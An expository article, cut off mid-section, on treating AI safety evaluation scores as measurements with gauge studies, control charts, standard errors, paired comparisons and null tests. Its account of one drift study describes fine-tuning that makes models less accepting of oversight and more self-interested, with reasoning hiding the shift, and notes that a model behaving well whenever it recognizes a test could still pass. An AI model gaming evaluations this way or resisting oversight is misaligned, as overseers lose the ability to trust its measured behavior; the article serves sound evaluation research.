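# Certifying the behavior of AI models with gauge studies, control charts and capability indices

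## Safety scores as measurements of a variable process

Statistical quality control is a branch of engineering that provides methods for judging a production process from a limited number of measurements. For about a century, manufacturers have used it to decide whether a measuring instrument is good enough to trust, whether a machine is running steadily and whether its output meets the customer's requirements. People who test AI models for safety also have to judge a variable process from limited measurements. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can refuse a dangerous request and fulfil the identical request a minute later. A safety score computed from such replies is an estimate, and a second run of the same test would usually give a somewhat different number.

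### Why the same request gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. The software adds that token to the text before the next step, so an early draw can affect the whole reply. For example, a reply that starts with "I can't" is much more likely to be a refusal than one that starts with "Sure".

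The temperature setting, which the model's operator can often choose, controls how random the draw is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a refusing first token is four times as likely as a complying one, and that no other token matters. The model then draws the complying token 20 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5 the ratio becomes 16 to 1 and the complying share falls to about 6 percent. At temperature 2 the ratio is 2 to 1 and the share is 33 percent. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

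In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times per model, using five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labeled the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests drew replies with different labels. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the labels of the five replies differed on 5.1 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1.

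Those percentages count any disagreement, including one between a refusal and a hedged answer, and they would rise with more replies per request. With only two labels, the average over the four models falls from 24.9 percent to 17.8 percent if partial compliance counts as unsafe, or to 11.4 percent if it counts as safe. None of the models has more than 12 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to much larger commercial models. A model whose labels vary is also not necessarily unsafe. Full compliance was rarest, at 3.0 percent, at temperature 1, where the labels varied most. Larsen suspects that some replies at that setting were too incoherent to be useful.

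Greedy decoding often doesn't remove the variation, though it should. In Larsen's test at temperature 0, Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4 percent of requests, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. The likely cause is that computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates the effect with a half-finished sentence about a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. If "eggs" and "butter" have nearly equal scores, a tiny numerical change can put "butter" ahead, and the rest of the text may then differ.

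The order of the additions changes between requests mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Parallel computing on graphics chips is usually blamed, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that a chip can repeat one matrix multiplication a thousand times with exactly the same result. The company also ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. When it used software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

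Scores also vary with hardware, computing resources and question format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the accuracy of one reasoning model under greedy decoding varied by up to 9 percent with the number and type of chips and the batch size. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that the computing resources given to an AI agent that writes software could shift its scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate leading models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out that changing the format of a question can reorder a ranking of models even at temperature 0. Most of this evidence comes from capability tests, and how much the same factors affect safety scores is a separate empirical question.

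### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to make harm more or less likely through its responses, and how severe that harm would be. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) distinguishes it from a test of specific capabilities. The user's request may be openly harmful, such as one for self-harm instructions, or well meant but risky, such as one for the right dose of a drug. According to the paper, a developer who calls a model safer than its predecessor means that the new model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

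Each test prompt is a probe, which the tester may give to the model once or many times. The judge is the person or model that labels each reply as safe or unsafe. The behavior rate is the probability that the model shows a given behavior, such as an unsafe reply, over a stated set of inputs and settings. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for AI systems in software engineering, likewise treats each output as one draw from a random process when the prompt, model and configuration are fixed. A behavior rate averages over these draws and over the input population, which is the set of requests, with their frequencies, that the rate is meant to describe. It does not reflect severity unless the definition of the behavior includes it.

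A request's failure rate also differs from its most common label. Larsen found that a single reply from Llama matched the majority label of 20 replies 92.5 percent of the time, and recommends several samples per request to get closer to that majority. But a request that draws three unsafe replies in 20 has a safe majority and a 15 percent failure rate. A persistent user would soon get an unsafe reply. Among the 454 request-model pairs in which Larsen saw at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts before the first full compliance was two.

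In a hypothetical refusal test, a developer draws 500 probes at random from a large pool of harmful requests and sends each one once to a fixed version of a model, at temperature 1 and with fixed standing instructions. A second model judges the replies and labels 20 of them unsafe. Before the test, the developer had set a maximum unsafe rate of 5 percent.

The estimated behavior rate is the mean, with each unsafe reply counted as 1 and each safe reply as 0:

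p = 20 / 500 = 0.04, or 4 percent.

Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points.

Two standard errors either side give a range from about 2.2 to 5.8 percent, which includes the developer's limit.

This standard error covers random variation from choosing probes and generating replies, but not errors by the judge. Suppose the true rate is 3 percent and the judge catches every unsafe reply but also flags 1 percent of the safe ones. The expected score is then almost 4 percent, and about a quarter of the recorded failures are false alarms. Using more probes would only estimate this wrong rate more precisely. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this kind of error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong.

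The score of 4 percent also doesn't show where the failures come from. The model may always reply unsafely to 4 percent of requests and never to the rest, or it may have a 4 percent chance of replying unsafely to any request. Repeating the test with the same 500 probes would give exactly 20 failures in the first case and a varying count in the second. It takes a designed study to split the total variation into its variance components, such as differences between requests and differences between repeated replies to the same request.

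### The factory sequence

A factory handles these problems in a fixed order. At a plant that makes steel shafts, engineers first qualify the gauge. Several operators measure the same shafts repeatedly, and the scatter shows how far a reading can stray from the shaft's true diameter. The engineers then plot production measurements over time to see whether the process is stable. If it is, they compute its capability by comparing the spread of diameters with the specification limits, the worst values the requirement allows. Finally, they decide whether to accept or reject the output.

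The order matters because each step relies on the result of the previous one. In *Making Sense of Gage R&R Analysis*, Harkins (2025) treats every reading as the true value plus an error from the measurement system, and says the purpose of checking a gauge is to get reliable data for control charts and capability studies. If the gauge drifts, a chart of shaft diameters shows that drift, and someone may adjust a machine that was working well. If the process is unstable, a capability figure describes a mixture of past conditions that may never recur.

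The decision to release an AI model depends much more on evidence of a stable process than the decision to accept a crate of factory parts does. An inspector who draws shafts at random from a finished crate can judge that crate without knowing how steadily the machine ran, because every shaft already exists. The replies that matter in a release decision don't exist yet, so accepting the model based on today's test means assuming that tomorrow's replies will come from the same process.

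Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, set a required level of consistency for a model acting as judge before measuring how consistent it was. They wanted to know whether the judge could tell from a partly finished arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. In one campaign, repeated rankings of the same candidates had a correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. In another, identical requests sent again the next day agreed at 0.78, against a required 0.99. Every request had arrived intact and the recorded settings had not changed. The project ended there, with its original question untested. The researchers estimated that a pilot with about 2 percent of the calls would have shown in advance that neither threshold was reachable. Their task was close to a worst case, because many candidates were nearly tied. A judge that only sorts replies into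 safe and unsafe may be far more consistent, but whoever runs the test still has to measure its consistency.

### Common and special causes

The second step, stability, rests on a distinction that Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, drew in the 1920s. Bell's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made equipment for the US telephone network. Its plants tended to readjust a process whenever a bad unit turned up, and many of those adjustments added variation. Shewhart devised the control chart to address this problem and sketched it in a memorandum of May 16, 1924, according to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. He published a book on the method in 1931.

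Shewhart separated chance causes of variation from assignable causes. Most people now call them common and special causes, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present in a stable process, and together they produce its routine variation. A special cause is a particular cause that somebody can find, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of steel, and it is worth tracking down. When only common causes are present, no particular cause explains any one bad unit, and the only way to get fewer bad units is to change the process itself.

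To tell the two apart, an engineer has to keep the measurements in the order they were taken. MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive at the University of St Andrews, describes this as a marked departure from the statistics of the time, which pooled observations regardless of order.

Suppose the developer in the refusal test repeats it every week and gets 4.0, 3.2, 5.0 and 4.4 percent. With a standard error of 0.9 points, these differences are unremarkable, and investigating the third week would waste time. If the rate jumped to 9 percent in the fifth week, the developer should look for a cause, such as new standing instructions, an update to the serving software, or a change in the judge. Engineers compute control limits from the process's past data to mark where routine variation ends. A process that stays within these limits is in control whether or not its results are good, so a model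 can be in control at an unsafe rate of 30 percent.

### How far the factory terms carry over

Some factory terms have a close counterpart in an AI evaluation, and others fit only loosely.

| In the factory | Nearest counterpart | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Part: the object measured | A stored reply, in a study of judges; a probe, in a study of the model | Good for a stored reply. Doubtful for a probe, since asking again produces a new reply |
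| Gauge: the measuring instrument | The test procedure, with its probes, settings and labeling instructions | Doubtful, since the probes also determine which behavior the test can see |
| Appraiser: the person who takes the reading | The judge | Good for a human judge. Doubtful for a model, which is partly an instrument and can change behind a fixed name |
| Process: the machine, materials and methods | The model, its serving system, its settings and the incoming requests | Doubtful, since users choose the requests and some of them hunt for failures |
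| Specification: limits on the dimensions of each part | A maximum unsafe rate, such as 5 percent | Doubtful, since the limit applies to many replies together and any one reply is simply safe or unsafe |

An operator can measure the same shaft twice with a caliper, and any difference between the readings comes from the measurement. Sending a probe twice is more like a crash test, which needs a second car for a second measurement, because the model generates a new reply each time. A difference between the results may come from the model, the judge or both. Having the judge relabel stored replies shows how much of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen could approximate this when a model had given five identical replies. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such sets from Qwen 2.5 and 1 of 643 from Llama.

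### What it means to certify a behavior

Certifying a model's behavior here means making a claim about the rate of a behavior, with the inputs, settings and risk of error all stated. No official body has to issue the certificate, and it doesn't declare the model safe in general. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that AI safety evaluations are experiments, and that readers should ask what each one measured and what claims that supports. A drug that slows the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells may have no effect on a third. Similarly, a refusal rate measured on plainly worded English requests is weak evidence about requests in other languages or requests disguised as fiction, so a certificate has to name the population its probes came from.

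For the refusal test, a certificate could state that this version of the model, at temperature 1 and with these standing instructions, gives unsafe replies to fewer than 6 percent of requests from the pool, as labeled by this judge. The risk of error depends on the rule for passing, which the developer must fix before seeing the results. Suppose the model passes if it gives 20 or fewer unsafe replies to 500 requests. A model with a true rate of 6 percent would pass about 3 percent of the time, and a worse model would pass less often. But the developer's actual requirement was 5 percent, and a model with a true rate of exactly 5 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time. A result of 20 unsafe replies is therefore fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 6 percent, but much weaker evidence that it is below 5 percent.

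## Telling a real behavioral difference from sampling noise

A developer who updates a model usually wants to know whether the new version is less safe than the old one. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 independent replies from each version, so that every reply answers a different, randomly drawn request. The old version gives 4 unsafe replies and the new one gives 9, so the measured rate rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. The standard error of the difference combines the errors of the two rates:

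SE = √(0.004 × 0.996 / 1000 + 0.009 × 0.991 / 1000) ≈ 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points.

The gap of 0.5 points is about 1.4 standard errors. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two samples from an unchanged model would differ by that much only 5 percent of the time. If both versions had a true unsafe-reply rate of 0.65 percent, about one comparison in five would show a gap of at least five unsafe replies.

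### The smallest detectable difference

A true increase from 0.4 to 0.9 percent could still matter a great deal to a developer with millions of users. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 percent. At 80 percent, it equals 2.8 standard errors. Measured differences scatter around the true one, so if the true difference were 1.96 standard errors, the threshold for significance, about half of all tests would fall short. Raising the success rate to 80 percent requires a true difference 0.84 standard errors larger, for a total of 2.8. With 1,000 replies per version, the minimum detectable difference is about 1 percentage point, twice the increase in the example.

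Setting 2.8 standard errors equal to 0.5 points and solving for the number of replies gives

n = 2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991) / 0.005² ≈ 4,050 replies per version.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the minimum detectable difference takes four times as many replies.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same two rates to show how poorly many published comparisons can separate real differences from noise. Researchers who study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly elsewhere, often report rates below 1 percent in open models. One well-known evaluation uses eight questions, which Kaplan counts as eight independent observations no matter how many replies the researchers collect.

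### Variation between probes and within them

Counting questions instead of replies makes sense if most of the variation lies between questions. Each probe has its own probability of drawing an unsafe reply from a given model. Between-probe variance measures how much those probabilities differ from one probe to the next. Within-probe variance measures how much repeated replies to the same probe differ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this split and several other standard methods from experimental statistics to the testing of language models. With n probes and K replies to each, the variance of the measured rate is

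Var = (between-probe variance + within-probe variance / K) / n.

More replies per probe shrink only the second term, while more probes shrink both. A tester who is limited to a fixed number of replies but can easily get more probes therefore gets the most precise estimate by sending each probe once. Repeats help when probes are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

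Miller advises against turning down the temperature to remove the within-probe term, though this would take fewer runs than repeating each probe. A lower temperature changes the behavior under test, and it can move variance from the within-probe term, which repeats can shrink, to the between-probe term, which they can't. For example, suppose a model's chances of answering "true" on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives the likelier answer, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

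The within-probe part can be large in a safety test. In Larsen's study of refusals, up to 28 percent of requests drew mixed labels. A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B differed from the majority label of 20 replies about 7.5 percent of the time, and the rate depended heavily on temperature. A single reply differed from the majority of five replies at the same temperature 1.3 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7 percent of the time at temperature 1.

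Some kinds of request were much less stable than others. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89.3 percent were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen suspects that the models lack a clear standard for whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. The judge also contributed to the mixed labels. When Larsen kept only the replies on which two judge models agreed, the share of mixed requests for two of the tested models fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent, although this filter can remove real variation along with the judges' errors.

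Even with a 7.5 percent error rate on individual requests, the average of single replies is still an unbiased estimate of the behavior rate. Testers don't need to repeat requests to estimate that rate, but they do need to repeat them to find out which requests are unreliable.

### What repeated replies are worth

Suppose a tester has only 100 probes, collects 10 replies to each, and labels 100 of the 1,000 replies unsafe. Treating the replies as independent gives a rate of 10 percent with a standard error of 0.95 points. But a probe that has drawn one unsafe reply is likelier than the others to draw a second. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the total variance that lies between probes. With m replies per probe and ρ = 0.6, the variance of the rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

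design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4.

The 1,000 replies therefore give only as much information as 1,000 / 6.4 ≈ 156 independent ones. The standard error is 2.4 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval widens from 8.1–11.9 percent to 5.3–14.7 percent. More replies to the same probes would hardly help, because even unlimited replies to one probe give no more information than 1/ρ ≈ 1.67 independent replies. The limit for all 100 probes is 167.

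Real tests show penalties of this size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among the 20 answers to each prompt, making its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. The correlation can be close to 1 at low temperature. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0, and counting all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated ratings of the same item by a model have the same limit. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item on the VerifyBench test were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

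Related questions form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Paraphrases of one harmful request would have a similar effect in a safety test.

The correction applies when the probes stand for a wider population. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the larger set of questions like them. If the claim concerns only the 100 probes in the example, the differences between them add no error, because the tester has measured all of them. Only the within-probe variance remains, which is 40 percent of the total of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09:

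SE = √(0.036 / 1000) = 0.006, or 0.6 points.

So the simple figure of 0.95 points is too small for a claim about the wider population and too large for a claim about these probes. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly in the population. A developer who reruns the same list of known attacks before every release needs only a claim about the fixed questions. A certificate about users' requests needs a claim about the population, and probes that represent those requests.

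### Comparing versions on the same probes

A tester who compares two versions can remove much of the between-probe variance by giving both the same probes. Suppose each version answers the same 500 probes once. The old version gives 40 unsafe replies and the new one gives 55, a rise from 8 to 11 percent. If the tester treats these as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 1.85 points, so the 3-point gap is only 1.6 standard errors.

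Now suppose that 32 probes drew unsafe replies from both versions, 8 from the old version only and 23 from the new version only. The other 437 probes drew safe replies from both. The evidence of a change comes from the 31 probes with different results. The standard error of the average probe-by-probe difference is

SE = √(31 − 15² / 500) / 500 ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points,

where 15 is the net number of added failures. The same 3-point gap is now 2.7 standard errors, which is clearly significant. This is a paired comparison, and it helps whenever the two versions tend to fail on the same probes. If each version answers every probe several times, the tester averages the replies to each probe, subtracts one version's average from the other's, and treats the result as one observation. Applying the design effect to each version's rate separately would be too cautious. *Who Gets Named* notes that when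 all models answer the same prompts, such a penalty corrects in the wrong direction.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing and averaging help on capability tests, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the tester treats their scores as separate samples. Either pairing the scores by question or averaging repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that once the comparison is paired, variation in a model's own answers usually exceeds the variation between questions. Repeats can therefore help much more when comparing models than when estimating a single rate. These tests all have right and wrong answers, so the balance may be different for refusals.

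### When a test finds no difference

A nonsignificant result may only mean that the sample was small. An equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90 percent confidence interval, shows how large a difference could still exist. If the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, the bound is ±2.9. The method uses a 90 percent interval because it runs two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a large decrease and one to rule out a large increase.

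Ideally, the tester decides beforehand how large a difference would matter. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, set a margin of ±2 points in advance and tested whether six models became less safe inside scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. Across more than 60,000 scored replies, a common scaffold called ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The drop was statistically significant but within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter by that standard. An average over six models is weaker evidence about any one of them. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, a different scaffold lowered one model's score by 16.8 points and raised another's by 18.8.

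A bound computed without a margin set in advance supports a weaker claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls it an exclusion bound, since it rules out larger effects but doesn't establish that smaller ones are negligible. The paper adds that effects below the bound could accumulate over repeated rounds. A developer who updates a model every month and finds each change within 3 points could still end the year with a much less safe model.

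### Null tests

All these calculations assume the standard error is right. A null test checks this by comparing two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The expected difference is zero even if the judge is biased, because the bias affects both samples equally. If null tests keep producing differences much larger than the standard error predicts, the analysis is missing a source of variation.

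Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used two kinds of null test to study methods that make models cheaper to run. In the simpler kind, an unmodified model answered each of 220 prompts twice, and a judge rated the replies on a seven-point scale. The mean difference was −0.05 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The second kind used speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. The rule for doing so leaves the full model's output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding, so a difference points to a software fault. During development, this test exposed two such faults that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

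Verdicts can change between runs even at temperature 0, so testers still need this step. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that 1.0 to 4.3 percent of refusal verdicts changed across repeated runs of unchanged models with greedy decoding. The changes nearly cancelled out, but one of the summary measures still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 across the runs. The paper treats that range as the limit of what its test can resolve.

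Passing a null test is no evidence that the judge is accurate, because a judge that labeled every reply safe would pass every time. The tester also has to show that the method detects a real change.

### A calibrated test for drift

Kaplan's drift study, from October 2026, combines these methods. It deliberately changed models' tendencies to find the smallest change that a test of their replies can detect. The study used two open models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

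The test has 30 questions on self-interest, such as whether the model declines access or resources that its task doesn't need, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each question, which makes 180 probes per topic. Kaplan added 35 harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench, without paraphrases. Each version of a model answered every probe twice at temperature 0.7. The main measure is the aligned rate, the share of replies that show the desired behavior. Hedged replies don't count as aligned. Kaplan computed the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, so that paraphrases of the same question didn't count as independent evidence.

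A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled the replies. Kaplan decided which answers counted as aligned and checked the labels of 20 replies by hand, while an AI assistant checked those and 40 more. When a reply took a clear position, the labels matched the reviewers' 96 percent of the time. Many replies took no clear position, and excluding them removed between 24 and 30 percent of Llama's paired replies. The main findings still held, but three marginal ones did not.

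Kaplan fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on a small set of examples, to produce known amounts of drift. Each training set had the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share with subtly harmful answers, which Kaplan calls the dose, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Most comparisons are with the version trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful advice from the effect of extra training. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals by itself. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 19 points after training on correct advice alone.

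Kaplan ran the null test on 40 configurations, each a combination of model, training and settings. On the self-interest probes, the difference between two samples of the same configuration averaged 0.6 points, and a typical pair was about 3 points apart. The 95 percent interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. The count was 1 of 40 for oversight and none for harmful requests. The null test didn't cover variation between server instances, where readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points.

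Kaplan then divided the variation in six of the self-interest comparisons into three parts. The models' own randomness accounted for 73 to 96 percent, the classifier for 2 to 16 percent, and question-to-question variation in the real differences between versions for up to 25 percent. Correlation among the paraphrases multiplied the variance by as much as three. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would. This applies only to random error, because the classifier's share measures how often it changes its label on a second reading and doesn't include mistakes it makes every time.

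The next table gives the minimum detectable difference, in percentage points, for six comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift. In one of them, the model received no extra training, but 100 exchanges with harmful medical answers preceded each probe in the conversation. In another, Llama was trained on prudent financial advice.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
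|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% dose vs. 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning on: harmful vs. correct exchanges in the conversation | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 0% dose vs. unmodified model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% dose vs. 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% dose vs. unmodified model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: prudent financial advice vs. 0% dose | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

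The self-interest figures are lowest for Qwen with reasoning on because it gave the aligned answer about 95 percent of the time, which left little room for variation. Llama gave the aligned answer about 63 percent of the time. Detecting a 5-point drift in Llama or in Qwen with reasoning off would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The harmful-request set is too small for most purposes because it could easily miss a 10-point fall in refusals.

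### A shift that reasoning hid

The effects of the doses depended strongly on whether Qwen reasoned before answering. The table shows the change in the aligned rate on self-interest, in percentage points, relative to the version trained only on correct answers.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
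| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the 75 percent version of Qwen looked unchanged, with an equivalence bound of ±2.9 points. With reasoning off, the same version gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. It also gave harmful answers to 42 percent of new medical questions, compared with 2 percent with reasoning on. A second judge, which rated replies from 1 to 7, also missed the shift when reasoning was on. The test was most precise with reasoning on, and even greater precision there would not have revealed the change.

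The bound has its own weaknesses. Kaplan computed it after the experiment, so it is an exclusion bound, and it leaves out the variation of up to 3 points between server instances. In the main runs, Kaplan also discarded replies in which the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this hid some of the drift. None of these problems comes close to explaining a 30-point gap.

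Measurements of the model's internal activity agreed with its replies without reasoning. Kaplan used another team's method for locating traits in that activity and found that, at the 75 percent dose, the reading for power-seeking had moved 71 percent of the way to its full-dose value. Such readings are hard to interpret alone, because training on correct advice had moved this one about twice as far as the harmful content then did.

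A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment at the 75 percent dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, which was often cut off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence seemed to hide part of the shift, though that evidence is weak. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in under 2 percent of replies, so the model did not appear to be forming misaligned plans in its reasoning and then concealing them in its answers.

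Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning gives the model's original safety training a chance to take effect. Reasoning also pushes every version toward the top of the scale, where scores have less room to differ, but this could explain only part of the gap. The cause matters less for testing than the fact that operators often shorten reasoning or turn it off to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off and reporting the setting. A certificate based on the default setting would cover only that setting.

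Combining topics into one score can also hide a shift. In a preliminary run with seven topics, the fully harmful version's overall aligned rate fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while its aligned rate on self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose self-interest and oversight for the main study because their rates had changed most, then wrote new questions for both. With the new questions, the drop on self-interest was 12 points.

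These results may not extend to other models. Both models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, each topic had only 30 or 35 questions, and most doses had only one training run. The jump between 75 and 90 percent with reasoning on could occur at a different point in a larger model or with a different training method. Kaplan didn't test commercial models or their providers' updates. The probes also look like tests, and two judge models rated this resemblance 6 out of 7 on average. Answers to the more test-like self-interest questions drifted no less than answers to the others, but a model that deliberately behaved well whenever it recognized a test could still pass.

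## How a gauge study divides the variation

Kaplan's division of the variation among the model, the classifier and the questions resembles a study that manufacturers run on their measuring instruments. A gauge repeatability and reproducibility (gauge R&R) study splits the variation in a set of measurements into repeatability, reproducibility and real differences between the things measured. General Motors developed one version in the 1960s and turned it over to the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a trade association, in 1989, according to Wheeler's *Problems With the AIAG Gauge R&R Study* (2021). Chrysler, Ford and General Motors had each set their own rules for suppliers, and in 1990 they agreed to issue a joint manual, according to the foreword to the third edition of AIAG's *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2002).

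### The crossed design and its model

In a crossed design, every appraiser measures every part several times. Harkins gives the example of 3 appraisers who each measure 10 parts 3 times, for a total of 90 readings. In the fourth edition of the manual, *Measurement Systems Analysis* (2010), AIAG asks for appraisers who normally use the instrument. It also asks for parts that cover the whole range of production if the study uses them to estimate process variation. The appraisers measure the parts in random order, which spreads any drift in the gauge evenly over the study. They don't know which part they are holding, so they can't repeat a remembered answer.

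For an AI evaluation, suppose a tester gives 50 stored replies, as the parts, to three judge models, as the appraisers. Each judge rates the harmfulness of every reply three times on a scale from 1 to 7, in a fresh conversation each time, for a total of 450 ratings. The analysis treats each rating as a sum of five terms:

rating = overall mean + item + judge + item-by-judge + repeat.

- The item term is how much more or less harmful this reply is than the average reply.
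- The judge term is how harsh or lenient this judge is overall.
- The item-by-judge term, or interaction, is a judge's particular reaction to one reply. For example, a judge that is usually lenient may be harsh about medical advice.
- The repeat term is whatever changes when the same judge rates the same reply again.

This is a random-effects model, in which each of the last four terms is an independent random draw with mean zero and its own variance. The total variance is therefore the sum of four variance components, written V(I), V(J), V(IJ) and V(R). V(R) is the repeatability. The statistics software company JMP defines reproducibility as V(J) + V(IJ) in *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026). Repeatability and reproducibility together make up the measurement error.

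Analysis of variance estimates the components from four mean squares, which are scaled averages of squared differences. The mean square for items, for example, measures how far apart the 50 replies' average ratings are. Those averages would differ somewhat even if all the replies were equally harmful, because judges are inconsistent and react differently to particular replies. A mean square can therefore mix several components, and the analyst separates them by subtraction, starting with the repeats. The next table shows the subtraction for the example, using made-up mean squares.

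| Source | Expected mean square | Observed | Component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | V(R) | 0.20 | V(R) = 0.20 |
| Item-by-judge | V(R) + 3V(IJ) | 0.65 | V(IJ) = (0.65 − 0.20) / 3 = 0.15 |
| Judges | V(R) + 3V(IJ) + 150V(J) | 8.15 | V(J) = (8.15 − 0.65) / 150 = 0.05 |
| Items | V(R) + 3V(IJ) + 9V(I) | 6.05 | V(I) = (6.05 − 0.65) / 9 = 0.60 |

The multipliers are numbers of ratings. Each judge rates each reply 3 times and gives 150 ratings in total, and each reply receives 9 ratings. Without repeats, the first row would be missing, and nobody could distinguish a judge's consistent reaction to a reply from one that changes from one rating to the next.

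In a worked example in AIAG's manual, with 10 parts, 3 appraisers and 3 trials, the interaction mean square is smaller than the one for repeats, so the estimated interaction variance is negative. AIAG sets it to zero and merges the interaction with the variation between repeats. Three appraisers are also too few to estimate the variation between appraisers precisely. AIAG's estimate of the standard deviation between them is 0.23, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 1.00. The upper limit for the whole measurement error is 1.03, about as large as the estimated standard deviation between the parts. In a study with three judge models, the estimated variation between judges would be about as uncertain, however many replies they rated.

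### The 10 and 30 percent thresholds

The components in the example add up to 1.00, and the measurement error is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.40, or 40 percent of the variance. AIAG's usual summary, %GRR, compares standard deviations instead:

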